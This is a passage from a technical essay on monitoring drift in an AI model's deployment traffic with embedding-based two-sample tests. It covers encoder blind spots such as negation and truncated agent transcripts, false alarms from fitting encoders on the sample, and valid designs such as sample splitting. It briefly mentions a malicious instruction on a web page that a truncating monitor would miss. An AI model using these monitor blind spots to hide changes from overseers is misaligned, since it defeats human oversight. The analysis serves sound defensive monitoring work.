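Each of these statistics compares distributions of embeddings. If the prompt distributions P and Q are equal, their embedding distributions are equal too. But the embedding distributions are also equal if P and Q differ only in the relative frequencies of prompts that the encoder maps to the same vector. A characteristic kernel does not help, because it guarantees only that different distributions of embeddings can be distinguished. Even with unlimited data and a perfect test, the developer would learn only whether P and Q differ in something the encoder preserves.

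Encoders that read the whole text rarely give different texts identical vectors, but they often give them nearly identical ones, sometimes when the texts call for opposite responses. *XSTest* (2023), a set of safety prompts, pairs harmless requests with unsafe ones made by minimal edits. For example, it pairs "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, with "kill a person".

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested for a similar problem in a working system. The system was meant to raise an alarm if a rewritten instruction no longer meant the same as the original. It did so when the cosine similarity between their embeddings fell below 0.60. Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In an instruction about trial participants with chest tightness, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug"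 left the similarity at 0.96. The system missed all 56 changes of meaning that Frias tried.

Such a change also has little effect on the MMD. Suppose embeddings have length 1, unrelated prompts have a cosine of 0.5, and the Gaussian kernel has σ = 1. Replacing some share of the copies of the "withhold" prompt with the "administer" prompt then gives a squared MMD about a tenth as large as replacing the same share with an unrelated prompt.

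Other encoders show the same pattern. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the sentence closer to the negation, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. This was an unfavourable example, because across sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer than the negation 77% of the time.

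Some embeddings do seem to represent a reversal. Frias points out that people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but restate it by changing most of the words, so comparing the two mixes meaning with wording. When word overlap was held equal, nine encoder set-ups ranged from chance level to fairly good at telling the same decision from the opposite one. The best two ranked a paraphrase as more similar than a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each type, so the individual figures are rough, but the choice of encoder clearly mattered.

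A two-sample test can also detect a change that a comparison of two sentences misses, because it combines evidence from many prompts. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined the text encoders of models that match images with captions. Adding "not" moved an embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction across concepts. If a tenth of deployment prompts gained a "not", the average embedding would move by about 0.024 along that shared direction. If prompts vary along it with a standard deviation of 0.1, this shift is about five standard errors with 1,000 prompts per sample. A classifier that found the direction would have a good chance of detecting the shift. Changes like those in *XSTest* involve a different word each time and may have no shared direction.

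### Long transcripts

Many encoders process only a limited number of tokens (words or pieces of words) and ignore the rest. Suppose the developer's encoder stops at 512 tokens and the prompts come from an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. Each transcript might run to 20,000 tokens and open with the same instructions and list of tools. If this opening fills the first 512 tokens, all 2,000 embeddings are identical and the p-value is 1, whatever happens later in the transcripts. A malicious instruction on a web page that the agent opens at step 40 would not affect the test.

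If the developer cuts each transcript into 40 pieces and averages their embeddings, a change confined to one piece moves the average only a fortieth as far as it moves that piece's embedding. Keeping the pieces separate avoids this dilution, but pieces of one transcript depend on one another, so the permutation test has to keep them together when it shuffles.

Even when a text fits within an encoder's length limit, a change to one sentence is harder to detect if the text is longer. In *ALEE*, Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026) altered the meaning of one English sentence at a time and tested whether encoders still placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the altered version. Accuracy averaged over the encoders was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences in one collection and 16% lower in another. None of the 14 encoders was perfect, and they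 detected added negations more reliably than antonyms or swaps of who did what to whom, so a test suite containing only negations would overstate how well an encoder detects changes in meaning. The loss of accuracy could be larger for agent transcripts, which are far longer than these texts.

### Directions missing from English prompts

Analysts often shorten embeddings before testing them, as Rabanser and colleagues did with images. A standard method, principal component analysis, finds the directions in which a set of embeddings varies most and keeps the first few. If an analyst fits it to an older evaluation set written entirely in English, with no overlap with the 2,000 prompts under test, the shortened encoder is a fixed function, so the permutation test is valid.

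Directions with little variation among English prompts may be the ones that separate English from other languages. Suppose an encoder has two coordinates. The first describes the topic and has variance 1. The second is 0 for English and 5 for Spanish. The second coordinate doesn't vary among English prompts, so keeping one principal component discards the language. If 30% of this week's users write in Spanish about the usual mix of topics, the shortened embeddings have exactly the same distribution as before. A test on them would have power no higher than its false alarm rate, however large the sample. With both coordinates, the average would have moved by 1.5, which hardly any test would miss. Missing this change matters if the model's safeguards work less well in Spanish.

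Real embeddings do not divide so neatly, and an English set usually contains some foreign words. But an encoder can also be trained to ignore which language a sentence is in. LaBSE, one of the best performers in the tests by Michail and colleagues, was trained to match sentences with their translations, which rewards placing the two close together. This helps with search across languages but makes it harder to detect that users have switched language.

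Choosing coordinates at random is safer than choosing them by their variation in English text. In *Measuring Distributional Shifts in Text*, Gupta, Rastegarpanah and colleagues (2023) kept random subsets of the coordinates from several encoders, the largest of which produced 1,536 coordinates. Sensitivity to drift improved little beyond about 256 coordinates. The differences between groups of texts were evidently spread over many coordinates, so a random subset preserved much of the difference.

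### How encoders compare

The same work by Gupta and colleagues contains one of the more direct comparisons of encoders for drift. They divided a baseline set of texts into ten clusters, assigned later texts to the nearest cluster, and measured how much the clusters' shares of the texts had changed. They used newsgroup posts and online comments, for which they varied the mix of categories, and Amazon food reviews from successive years. Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, consistently did poorly. TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, and BERT, an early language model, did well in some cases and badly in others. Google's Universal Sentence Encoder and two OpenAI embedding models consistently did well, though none was always best.

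All these encoders are old by now, and the shifts were mainly changes of subject, which embeddings capture well. The results provide little evidence about small changes of wording within a subject. Clustering loses more information, because a change inside one cluster leaves each cluster's share of the data unchanged.

The method did find a real problem in the search queries of an online design service. Gupta and colleagues monitored 1.3 million queries over two and a half months against a baseline of 500,000. Drift rose in the fifth week and stayed high. Most of it came from one cluster of gibberish and non-English queries, and engineers had changed how the system processed such queries that same week. An encoder that had dropped the directions separating those queries from ordinary English might have missed the change.

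Which of two shifts measures as larger can depend on the type of representation. *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) compared how much writing by people and by language models changed over time. Measured with sentence embeddings, which reflect meaning, the human writing changed more in roughly 70% to 80% of matched pairs. With TF-IDF, which reflects vocabulary, it changed more in only about a quarter of them. A second sentence encoder, E5-Large, gave results consistent with the first. *When Meaning Stays the Same, but Models Drift* (2025), a study of drift in model outputs, likewise found that three related sentence encoders ranked the models consistently.

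Agreement among similar encoders is weak evidence that they haven't missed a difference, because similar training can leave them with the same gaps. A developer would learn more by adding a different type of representation, such as word counts, and correcting for the extra test. Word counts would distinguish "withhold" from "administer" as sharply as they distinguish any other two words.

Sensitivity also varies between languages. Michail and colleagues found that encoders distinguished meanings better in languages with more text in a widely used training collection. The rank correlations between amount of text and performance were 0.77 and 0.73 in two datasets. A developer may therefore notice that a language with little online text makes up a larger share of traffic, but miss a change in what its speakers are asking for.

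## Why fitting the embedding on one sample invalidates the test

The limit on false alarms holds for any encoder whose training ended before the developer drew either sample. But a developer may want an encoder trained for this task, and the 1,000 evaluation prompts are the obvious training data because they show what traffic looked like when the developer measured the harm rate. Fitting an encoder to them breaks the second premise of the developer's argument, because the embeddings may not be exchangeable even when the prompts are.

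Suppose an extreme encoder, trained on the evaluation sample, outputs 1 for any prompt in its training data and 0 for any other. Suppose also that P = Q, each sample has 1,000 prompts, and no prompt occurs twice in the pooled sample. The evaluation prompts all get a 1 and the deployment prompts all get a 0, so the two averages differ by 1. A shuffle puts roughly 500 ones in each group, which typically leaves a difference of about 0.02. No shuffle comes near the observed difference, so with 999 shuffles the p-value is 0.001, and the test rejects every time whether or not traffic has changed.

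The proof of the guarantee relied on the fact that shuffling the pool before the developer received it would make no difference. Here it would change the encoder's training data: a deployment prompt that traded places with an evaluation prompt would get a 1. The developer's own shuffles come after the fit, and the ones stay with the original evaluation prompts wherever those prompts go. If φ is the encoder, it is enough for the test that

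$$(\varphi, Z_1,\dots,Z_N) \overset{d}{=} (\varphi, Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(N)})$$

for every permutation σ. This is true when the pool is exchangeable and φ is independent of it. It is false when φ depends on which prompts occupy the first 1,000 places.

### A milder case: fitting an average

No one would use that encoder, but ordinary fitting produces a weaker form of the same asymmetry. About the simplest thing one can fit is an average. Suppose P = Q and the embeddings are standard normal in d dimensions, so that each coordinate is independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The developer computes the mean x̄ of the n evaluation embeddings and gives every prompt z the score

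$$s(z) = \lVert z - \bar{x} \rVert^2,$$

its squared distance from that mean. High scores mark unusual prompts, and the developer tests whether deployment prompts score higher on average.

Each evaluation prompt x<sub>i</sub> is part of the mean, and pulls it slightly towards itself:

$$x_i - \bar{x} = \Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big)x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\neq i} x_j .$$

Each coordinate of this difference has variance (1 − 1/n)² + (n − 1)/n², which simplifies to 1 − 1/n. A deployment prompt y played no part in the mean, so the variances of y and x̄ simply add, giving 1 + 1/n. Summing over the d coordinates,

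$$\mathbb{E}\,s(x_i) = d\Big(1-\frac{1}{n}\Big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,s(y) = d\Big(1+\frac{1}{n}\Big).$$

With n = 1, this is nearly the same as the extreme encoder, because the only evaluation prompt equals the sample mean and scores zero, while any new prompt scores higher.

For the developer's 768 dimensions and 1,000 evaluation prompts, the averages are 767.2 and 768.8. Single scores have a standard deviation of √(2d), or about 39, so a gap of 1.5 is invisible in any one prompt. Anyone trying to tell from its score which sample a prompt came from would be right about 51% of the time. But the test compares averages of 1,000 scores. The standard error of the difference between two such averages is 2√(d/n), or 1.75, and the gap is 2d/n. Dividing one by the other,

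$$\frac{2d/n}{2\sqrt{d/n}} = \sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},$$

which is 0.88 here. The statistic therefore varies around 0.88 standard errors instead of around zero. The shuffled values still centre on zero, so a one-sided test at α = 0.05 rejects when the statistic passes about 1.645 standard errors. It does so 22% of the time. A developer who ran this test every week could expect eleven or twelve false alarms in a year without drift, instead of two or three.

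If the deployment sample has n′ prompts, the bias in standard errors becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\cdot\frac{n'}{n+n'}}.$$

| Evaluation prompts | Deployment prompts | Bias, in standard errors | False alarm rate at α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1.96 | 62% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.37 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.88 | 22% |
| 1,000 | unlimited | 1.24 | 34% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 9% |

Collecting more deployment prompts raises the false alarm rate, because it reduces the noise but not the bias. More evaluation prompts slowly lower the rate, since the bias shrinks faster than the noise. With samples of equal size, bringing the rate down to 6% would take about 95,000 prompts in each.

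The bias can also hide drift. If traffic narrowed to a few uses, deployment prompts might lie closer to the old average than before. A 0.2% fall in their average squared distance from that average would cancel the bias exactly, and the two samples would look alike despite the drift.

Real embeddings are not standard normal. They vary much more in some directions than in others, and their coordinates are correlated. If λ<sub>1</sub>, …, λ<sub>d</sub> are the variances along the principal directions of normally distributed embeddings, the same derivation goes through with d replaced by an effective dimension,

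$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{(\lambda_1+\dots+\lambda_d)^2}{\lambda_1^2+\dots+\lambda_d^2}.$$

If the embeddings have 768 coordinates but an effective dimension of 100, the false alarm rate at n = 1,000 is about 9%. So the figures in the table are somewhat too high for an encoder whose embeddings concentrate in a few directions.

Few developers, however, would stop at an average. Suppose the developer also estimates how the coordinates vary together and uses this to compute the Mahalanobis distance, a standard score for outliers. The average squared distance of the 1,000 evaluation prompts is still 767, and algebra shows that none of their squared distances can exceed 998. New prompts from the same standard normal distribution average about 3,300. The two groups do not overlap, and the test behaves like the one with ones and zeros. Even with 10,000 evaluation prompts, the averages would be 768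 and 832, a gap that random shuffles would never produce in practice.

Principal component analysis has a similar effect when the developer fits it to the evaluation prompts under test rather than to an older set, as the earlier example did. Standard normal embeddings have no preferred direction, but the first component is still the direction in which these 1,000 prompts happen to vary most. Their variance along it is about (1 + √(d/n))², or 3.5, while new prompts have a variance of 1. A comparison of means might miss this difference, but the MMD with a Gaussian kernel is sensitive to spread and would reject nearly every time on that coordinate. If the evaluation prompts have a few truly dominant directions, the first components are much less distorted.

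### Evidence from trained encoders

A neural network has millions of parameters, but its developers usually train it on far more than 1,000 items and take steps against overfitting. Experiments are needed to measure how much asymmetry remains. In *Dataset Inference for Self-Supervised Models*, Dziedzic, Duan and colleagues (2022) came close to running the developer's test on images. They looked for traces of an encoder's private training data as evidence that someone had stolen the encoder. They fitted a density model to the encoder's embeddings of some training images, then compared the likelihoods it assigned to other training images and to images the encoder had never processed. For photographs of house numbers, the original training and test sets had different distributions, so they pooled the two and split them again at random, which made P = Q by construction.

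The training images nevertheless came out as more probable, with a p-value of about 3 × 10<sup>−125</sup>. In the weakest of three cases, an encoder trained on the large ImageNet collection, the p-value was 6 × 10<sup>−14</sup>. Encoders trained on other data gave p-values from 0.08 to 0.62 on the same images, as expected when nothing distinguishes the samples. The difference therefore came from the data each encoder was trained on.

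These tests used many more images than the developer has prompts. The ImageNet comparison used 100,000 training images, and the gap was about seven standard errors. With a hundredth of the data, the gap would be about 0.7 standard errors, which would still give a one-sided 5% test a false alarm rate of roughly 17%.

In *Quantifying Training Membership Information in the Hyperspherical Embedding Geometry*, Öztürk and Marcel (2026) trained 180 face recognition models on between 1,000 and about 206,000 people to test whether photographs of one person cluster more tightly if that person was in the training set. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen person from the training set scores higher on a measure of this clustering than a randomly chosen person outside it, so chance is 0.5. After the longest training, the best single measure reached an AUC of about 1.0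 for models trained on 1,000 people and between 0.64 and 0.73 for those trained on 100,000. Longer training widened the gap, but network size mattered little.

An AUC of 0.64 is too low to decide reliably whether one person was in the training data, but a two-sample test would detect it easily. With 1,000 items per sample, a rank test rejects at α = 0.05 once the observed AUC passes about 0.52, and 0.64 is eleven standard errors above chance. Face recognition is an unfavourable case because its training objective explicitly pulls photographs of the same person together and the measures use several photographs at once. But a developer who fine-tunes a text encoder on only 1,000 evaluation prompts would be at the small-data end of the range, where the separation was nearly complete.

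### Fitting with the labels of both samples

A developer can reasonably make the test more sensitive by training the encoder to tell evaluation prompts from deployment prompts, because such an encoder emphasises whatever has changed. But the test is invalid if the developer then runs it on the 2,000 prompts used for training, a practice that *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) calls "double dipping".

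Kübler, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Kernel Tests Without Data Splitting*, included this mistake in their experiments as the "naive" method. The procedure starts from a menu of kernels and computes an estimate of the squared MMD with each. It then combines the estimates, choosing the weights that put the total as many standard errors above zero as possible, subject to a constraint that reflects the fact that a squared MMD cannot be negative. Finally it compares the result with the threshold that would be right if someone had fixed the weights in advance, 1.645 standard errors at α = 0.05. (The estimates use each observation only once, which makes them approximately normal, so no shuffling is needed.)

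The false-alarm experiments drew both samples from the same source, which was either a standard normal distribution, images of handwritten digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels, or points scattered around nine centres in a plane. The main experiments used sets of one, two or six kernels, made up of Gaussian kernels with different bandwidths and a linear kernel. Every method that accounted for the choice of kernel weights kept its false-alarm rate at about 5%, but the naive method did not.

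Kübler and colleagues give the naive false alarm rates only as a graph, but their theory yields exact figures for a simple case. Suppose the kernels give independent estimates, each standard normal when P = Q. The best weights are then zero for the negative estimates, and the naive method rejects when the squares of the positive ones add up to more than 1.645². That happens 5% of the time with one kernel, 11% with two and 43% with six. Kernels computed on the same data are correlated, so actual rates differ and can be higher. With two positively correlated kernels, the constraint allows a wider range of weights and the rate rises above 11%, to as much as 18%.

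The reason is visible in a decomposition that they use. If the data can lead the developer to any one of several tests, the overall false alarm rate is

$$\Pr(\text{reject}) = \sum_i \Pr(\text{choose test } i)\;\Pr(\text{test } i \text{ rejects} \mid \text{choose test } i).$$

The usual threshold gives test i a 5% chance of rejecting, averaged over all possible data. But the developer uses test i only on the data that made it look best, and it rejects more often on those data.

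The test is also invalid if a developer trains nothing but tries five public encoders and reports the smallest p-value. If the five results were independent, the false alarm rate at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 23%. Encoders applied to the same prompts tend to agree, so the true rate is probably between 5% and 23%.

Overfitting can also be mistaken for power. In another experiment, Kübler and colleagues compared two different distributions, P and Q, with matching averages for x, x² and x³. They used kernels that compare only those averages and so cannot tell P from Q. The valid methods rejected 5% of the time, and the naive method rejected more often. Its rejections were correct, since P and Q did differ, but they came from noise and would have been as common if P and Q had been identical. A developer who compared methods by how often they detected a known shift would have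 preferred the naive one.

Learned encoders have far more than six weights. Suppose the developer fits a linear classifier to all 2,000 embeddings by least squares, with one coefficient for each of the 768 coordinates and an intercept. If P = Q, the labels are random with respect to the embeddings, so the classifier would be right half the time on new prompts. On the prompts used to fit it, however, it explains an average of 768/1,999, or 38%, of the variation in the labels and classifies about 79% of the prompts correctly. Accuracy of 52.7% was enough to reject P = Q with 1,000 held-out rows, so a developer who mistook the 79% for held-out accuracy would report overwhelming evidence of drift.

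### Why shuffling afterwards does not help

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Two-Sample Testing*, warn that a test will reject far too often if its kernel is chosen on the test data. Shuffling the labels after the choice does not prevent this, even though a permutation test takes its threshold from the data and not from a formula.

In the classifier example, the developer keeps the fitted boundary and shuffles the labels 999 times. The boundary was fitted without the shuffled labels, so it agrees with about 50% of them each time, give or take a percentage point. It agrees with 79% of the real labels because the developer chose it to match them. If the developer had fitted the classifier to any of the shuffled labellings, that labelling would have scored about 79% too. The real labelling's score is exceptional among those compared because the classifier was fitted to that labelling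 and not to the other 999.

Fitting the encoder to the evaluation sample alone makes the comparison unfair in the same way, even though the encoder never receives the deployment prompts, because only the real labelling puts all of its training data in one group. Running more shuffles only measures the resulting difference more precisely. Avoiding the safety grades and any training objective that involves telling the samples apart doesn't help either, because the score in the milder case used neither the grades nor such an objective. The developer can restore validity by changing when the encoder is fitted or which prompts it is fitted to.

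### Public encoders and public evaluation sets

A pretrained encoder can cause the same problem even if the developer fits nothing. Suppose the evaluation prompts come from a public collection such as WildChat, and the encoder was trained on web text that included it. This week's traffic is private, so it cannot have been in the training data. Even if P = Q, the two samples differ in whether the encoder was trained on them.

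It is hard to tell how often this happens. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a text retrieval benchmark, notes that makers of embedding models usually train on the training split of a public dataset, not the test split. It adds that the test split can still enter through the web text used in pretraining, and that no one can rule this out even when the makers disclose their datasets. Not all makers do. Of 33 video-embedding models in *MVEB* (2026), 15 had disclosed training data that overlapped with the benchmark's tasks, 11 were reported to have no overlap, and seven had undisclosed training datasets.

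*Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes a score for text-embedding models, the percentage of a benchmark's datasets that a model was not trained on. The model e5-mistral-7b-instruct scores 95%. For a drift test, this percentage matters less than whether the developer's evaluation set is in the other 5%. The score also counts a model as trained on a dataset if it was trained on a different portion of it. This training does not necessarily harm the test, because the encoder can still be independent of the prompts the developer drew.

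Training a language model on a set of texts can break exchangeability, as is well established. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) uses this effect to detect models that trained on a benchmark. If the questions in a benchmark file are exchangeable and the model is independent of them, the model should assign the published order the same probability, on average, as a random order. A model that trained on the file may have learned the order, and would then assign it a higher probability. The null hypothesis is that the model is independent of the data, which is the same condition the developer's encoder has to satisfy. The dependence that reveals contamination in their test produces a false alarm in a drift test.

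Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text mixed with ten benchmark files, most of them cut to around 1,000 questions. The permutation version of their test did not detect the files that appeared once, which had p-values between 0.10 and 0.54. All seven files that appeared ten times or more had the lowest p-value the number of shuffles allowed. In a finer experiment, detection became feasible at around four copies. When they tested public models of the time, only one individual benchmark gave a low p-value, 0.001 for one model, which they consider borderline given how many tests they ran. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) later used the method on models of about seven billion parameters and flagged four multilingual benchmarks in all three of the instruction-tuned models it names. These results are less conclusive than the controlled ones because a file that was never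 in random order can also trigger the method.

Two differences limit what this implies for drift tests. The method detects whether a model has memorized the order of a file's contents, but a drift test does not depend on order. An encoder could place every prompt from its training data slightly closer to the centre, as in the milder case, without retaining any of their order. The method also needs the probabilities that a language model assigns to text, which many encoders do not produce.

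Research suggests that embedding models commonly retain traces of their training data. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) was an early attempt to infer from a text-embedding model whether a pair of sentences had been in its training data. *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?* (2025) examines the table of kernel similarities between embeddings, which a developer would also use to compute the MMD. Fine-tuning a model on a dataset changes these similarities more if the items are new to the model than if it had already trained on them. In *MultiMem* (2026), Wang, Boenisch and colleagues measured memorisation in models that learn to match text with images, video or audio, and found that text contributed most.

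No one appears to have published a measurement of how often a two-sample test on prompts rejects without drift because a pretrained text encoder's training data included one of the samples. Dziedzic and colleagues tested only images and left language to future work. *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)* (2026) offers indirect and mildly reassuring evidence. When it altered the texts in its English datasets, models with known exposure to a dataset lost no more accuracy than models without, which suggests that they did not rely heavily on memorised wording. But accuracy on a task can hold up while the distribution of embeddings shifts slightly, and a slight shift is enough to cause a false alarm.

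The effect is hard to measure because public and private prompts usually differ in other ways. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) notes that studies often treat texts from before a certain date as training data and later ones as new, and may then mistake a difference between periods for an effect of training. Öztürk and Marcel quantify a similar confusion. For models trained on 100,000 people, training raised the AUC by 0.21 above chance, and they estimate that replacing frontal photographs with a mixture of frontal and profile views would add 0.26. A developer comparing a public evaluation set with private traffic has the reverse problem, because when the test rejects, some unknown part of the difference comes from the encoder's training history.

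Even a faint trace of training exposure in the embedding can matter. Suppose a prompt from the training data scores higher than a new one 52% of the time. The score is almost useless for telling whether any single prompt was in the training data, but in a one-sided rank test of that score, with 1,000 prompts per sample and P = Q, the trace would raise the false alarm rate from 5% to about 46%. A general statistic such as the MMD is sensitive to differences in many directions and might hardly respond to the same trace, so the effect depends on the developer's choice of statistic as well as on the encoder.

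## Learning an embedding without losing validity

A developer can train an encoder on her own prompts and still keep the false alarm rate within α. Let D stand for everything that went into the fit, including the training prompts, their labels, the random seeds and any choices made along the way. Let W<sub>1</sub>, …, W<sub>m</sub> be the prompts whose labels the test will shuffle. The earlier condition on the encoder extends to all of D: the test is valid if P = Q implies

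$$(D, W_1,\dots,W_m) \overset{d}{=} (D, W_{\sigma(1)},\dots,W_{\sigma(m)})$$

for every permutation σ. Someone who knew all of D would then still consider every order of the W's equally likely. As far as the shuffles are concerned, an encoder computed from D is a fixed function, and the earlier proof applies unchanged.

The simplest way to meet the condition is to make D and the W's independent. English, Lai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* that Pr(p ≤ α | D) ≤ α in that case. The bound holds for the particular encoder the developer ends up with, however poor it is. The condition is weaker than independence, though, and some designs meet it without making D and the W's independent.

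### Splitting each sample

The developer randomly splits each sample, say into 500 prompts for training and 500 for testing. She trains the encoder on the 1,000 training prompts and their labels, freezes it, and runs the permutation test on the 1,000 held-out prompts. If P = Q and the prompts are independent, the held-out prompts are draws from one distribution, whatever happened in training. She can therefore use the labels, stop training early or try fifty architectures without invalidating the test, as long as she uses only the training half to do so.

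*Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* proposes a kernel to train and a target to train it for. The kernel is

$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \varepsilon\big]\,q(x,y),$$

where φ is a neural network, κ and q are Gaussian kernels, and ε lies between 0 and 1. For the developer, x and y could be the 768-number embeddings from a public encoder, with φ a small network on top. Training adjusts φ, ε and both bandwidths. The terms in ε and q keep the kernel characteristic even if φ sends different prompts to the same point, so a failed training run weakens the test without making it blind to any difference in the embeddings.

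The target comes from an approximation to the test's power. With n held-out prompts per sample,

$$\text{power} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{n}\,\mathrm{MMD}^2}{\sigma} - \frac{r}{\sqrt{n}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, r/n is the value that the estimated squared MMD must exceed for a rejection, and σ/√n is the standard deviation of that estimate when the distributions differ. As n grows, the first term grows and the second shrinks, so the most powerful kernel is roughly the one with the largest ratio MMD²/σ. Training maximises an estimate of this ratio on the training half. Maximising the MMD alone would be a mistake, since multiplying the kernel by ten multiplies the squared MMD by ten and leaves the test exactly as it was.

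A classifier trained on the same half gives a weaker test, partly because accuracy gives marginal and confident predictions equal weight. The classifier is also a single function fixed before the held-out data are used, whereas the deep-kernel test fixes only a representation and then uses the held-out data to find the function that best separates the samples. In an ablation over four datasets, average power was 76% for the full method, 60% for the same kernel trained with the usual classifier loss, and 55% for a test based on a classifier's accuracy.

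The main experiments included real and computer-generated handwritten digits, and measurements from simulated particle collisions that did or did not produce a Higgs boson. They also compared CIFAR-10, a standard set of test images, with CIFAR-10.1, a later attempt to collect more images of the same kind. These are some of the powers at α = 0.05:

| Comparison | Items per sample | Classifier accuracy | Gaussian kernel, tuned bandwidth | Deep kernel |
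|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated digits | 200 | 19% | 19% | 56% |
| Real and generated digits | 400 | 65% | 36% | over 99% |
| Higgs and background collisions | 1,000 | 8% | 13% | 11% |
| Higgs and background collisions | 5,000 | 59% | 66% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 | 1,031 | 45% | 32% | 74% |

The CIFAR comparison is close to the developer's problem. Image classifiers score worse on CIFAR-10.1 than on the original test set, but an earlier classifier-based test had not detected a difference between the two sets. The deep kernel, trained on 1,000 images from each set, detected one in about three runs out of four. The results on 1,000 collision events show that when the signal is faint and the sample small, a flexible kernel may do no better than a Gaussian kernel with one tunable parameter.

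### What the split costs

Prompts used for training are unavailable for the test. Suppose that with 1,000 prompts per sample, drift shifts a fixed statistic, such as a difference in average scores, to three standard errors above zero. A one-sided test at α = 0.05 would detect it 91% of the time. If half the prompts are used for training, 500 per sample remain, the same shift is only 2.1 standard errors, and power falls to 68%. An even split therefore improves power only if training raises the signal-to-noise ratio by more than 41% (a factor of √2).

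English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, measured the cost on clustered points in the plane. Both distributions had nine clusters in the same places, but in one of them the clusters were round and in the other most were stretched along a diagonal. With 360 points per sample, a Gaussian-kernel MMD test gave these results:

| How the bandwidth was chosen | Power |
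|---|---|
| Median distance, no tuning | 6% |
| Tuned on half the sample, tested on the other half | 56% |
| Tuned on 360 extra points per distribution, tested on the full sample | 96% |

Tuning was necessary here, but using part of the sample for it reduced power by 40 percentage points. Some of that loss comes from tuning on 180 points instead of 360. MMD-FUSE, which combines many kernels without splitting the sample, reached 93% power.

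Theory gives limited help in choosing how to split the data between training and testing. *Learning Deep Kernels* derives a bound on power that is largest when the training set grows like (N√log N)<sup>3/4</sup>, where N is the total amount of data. If N grew a hundredfold from 2,000, the training set would grow only about 38-fold, so larger datasets should devote a smaller share to training. The best share at 2,000 cannot be determined from this result. The developer also cannot find it by trying several splits and reporting the smallest p-value, which would be the same mistake as trying five encoders.

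### Two denoisers on a split sample

Two tests published in October 2026 borrow from the generative models that produce images by gradually removing noise. One is the path-based test of English and colleagues, which would work as follows on the developer's embeddings.

1. On the evaluation training half, train a network to recover an embedding from a copy with random noise added. Train a second network on the deployment training half.
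2. Add noise to each held-out embedding and let both networks try to recover the original. The prompt's score is the second network's squared error minus the first's, averaged over many noise levels.
3. Compare the average score of the held-out evaluation prompts with that of the held-out deployment prompts, and shuffle the scores to get a p-value.

Ideal networks would agree at any given noise level only when P = Q. Real networks trained on a few hundred examples are far from ideal, but their errors do not raise the false-alarm rate. The same two networks score every held-out prompt without using its label, so the scores are exchangeable when P = Q. The test has power if each network fits its own distribution better than the other network does.

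In three of the four benchmarks, the second sample was a contaminated copy of the first, with one item in ten from a new class. That resembles traffic in which a tenth of the prompts are of a new kind. The fourth used ten-dimensional data that differed only in how two coordinates were correlated. Every method received the same total amount of data, and there were four variants of the new test:

| Benchmark | Training and test items per sample | Best new variant | Best existing test |
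|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-dimensional mixtures | 1,000 + 1,000 | 68% | 46% |
| Digit 3, some 8s | 200 + 200 | 67% | 42% |
| Left-lung scans, some right | 200 + 200 | 97% | 64% |
| Sneakers, some ankle boots | 100 + 100 | 73% | 50% |

The comparison slightly overstates the new test's performance, because the best variant changed from one benchmark to another. On the digits the four variants ranged from 50% to 67%, and on the sneakers two of them did worse than an existing kernel test that needs no split. A developer would have to choose a variant in advance or by using only the training half. English and colleagues also trained every network for a fixed number of steps, with no early stopping.

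Each held-out prompt also gets its own score, so the developer can read the prompts that contributed most to a rejection. In a two-dimensional example with 10% contamination, the scores ranked the contaminating points almost perfectly when those points formed a new cluster, but less well when they shared a centre with an existing cluster. The p-value applies to the two samples as a whole, and a high score does not prove that a particular prompt is new.

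### Fitting on the pooled prompts without labels

An encoder can be trained on all 2,000 prompts, including those under test, as long as training doesn't use the labels that show which sample each prompt came from. Principal component analysis is a simple example. In the earlier example with one coordinate for topic and one for language, fitting it to English prompts discarded the language coordinate. Suppose the developer instead fits it to the pooled sample, where 30% of the deployment prompts, and so 15% of the pool, are in Spanish. The language coordinate then has variance 25 × 0.15 × 0.85, or about 3.2, compared with 1 for topic. Language therefore becomes the first component, and a test on that component would be very unlikely to miss the change.

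Tian, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Data Representation Learning for Non-parametric Two-sample Testing*, add a labelled stage. They credit Biggs, Schrab and Gretton, who developed MMD-FUSE, with pointing out that learning from the pool leaves the false alarm rate alone once the labels are gone. Their own procedure has three stages:

1. Shuffle the pooled sample, discard the labels and train an autoencoder on it. This is a pair of networks, one that compresses each item and one that reconstructs it. Keep the compressing network, φ.
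2. Split the samples. On the training part, with its labels, train a classifier or a deep kernel g on top of φ.
3. Run a permutation test on the remaining part, using φ and g.

The held-out prompts helped shape φ, so they are not independent of it. The argument for sample splitting therefore does not apply, but a symmetry argument does. Suppose P = Q, so that the whole pool is exchangeable, and let σ be any permutation that rearranges the held-out prompts and leaves the training prompts in place.

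- The set of 2,000 prompts is the same after σ as before. The first stage uses only that set, so φ is the same.
- The training prompts and their labels are also the same, so g is the same.
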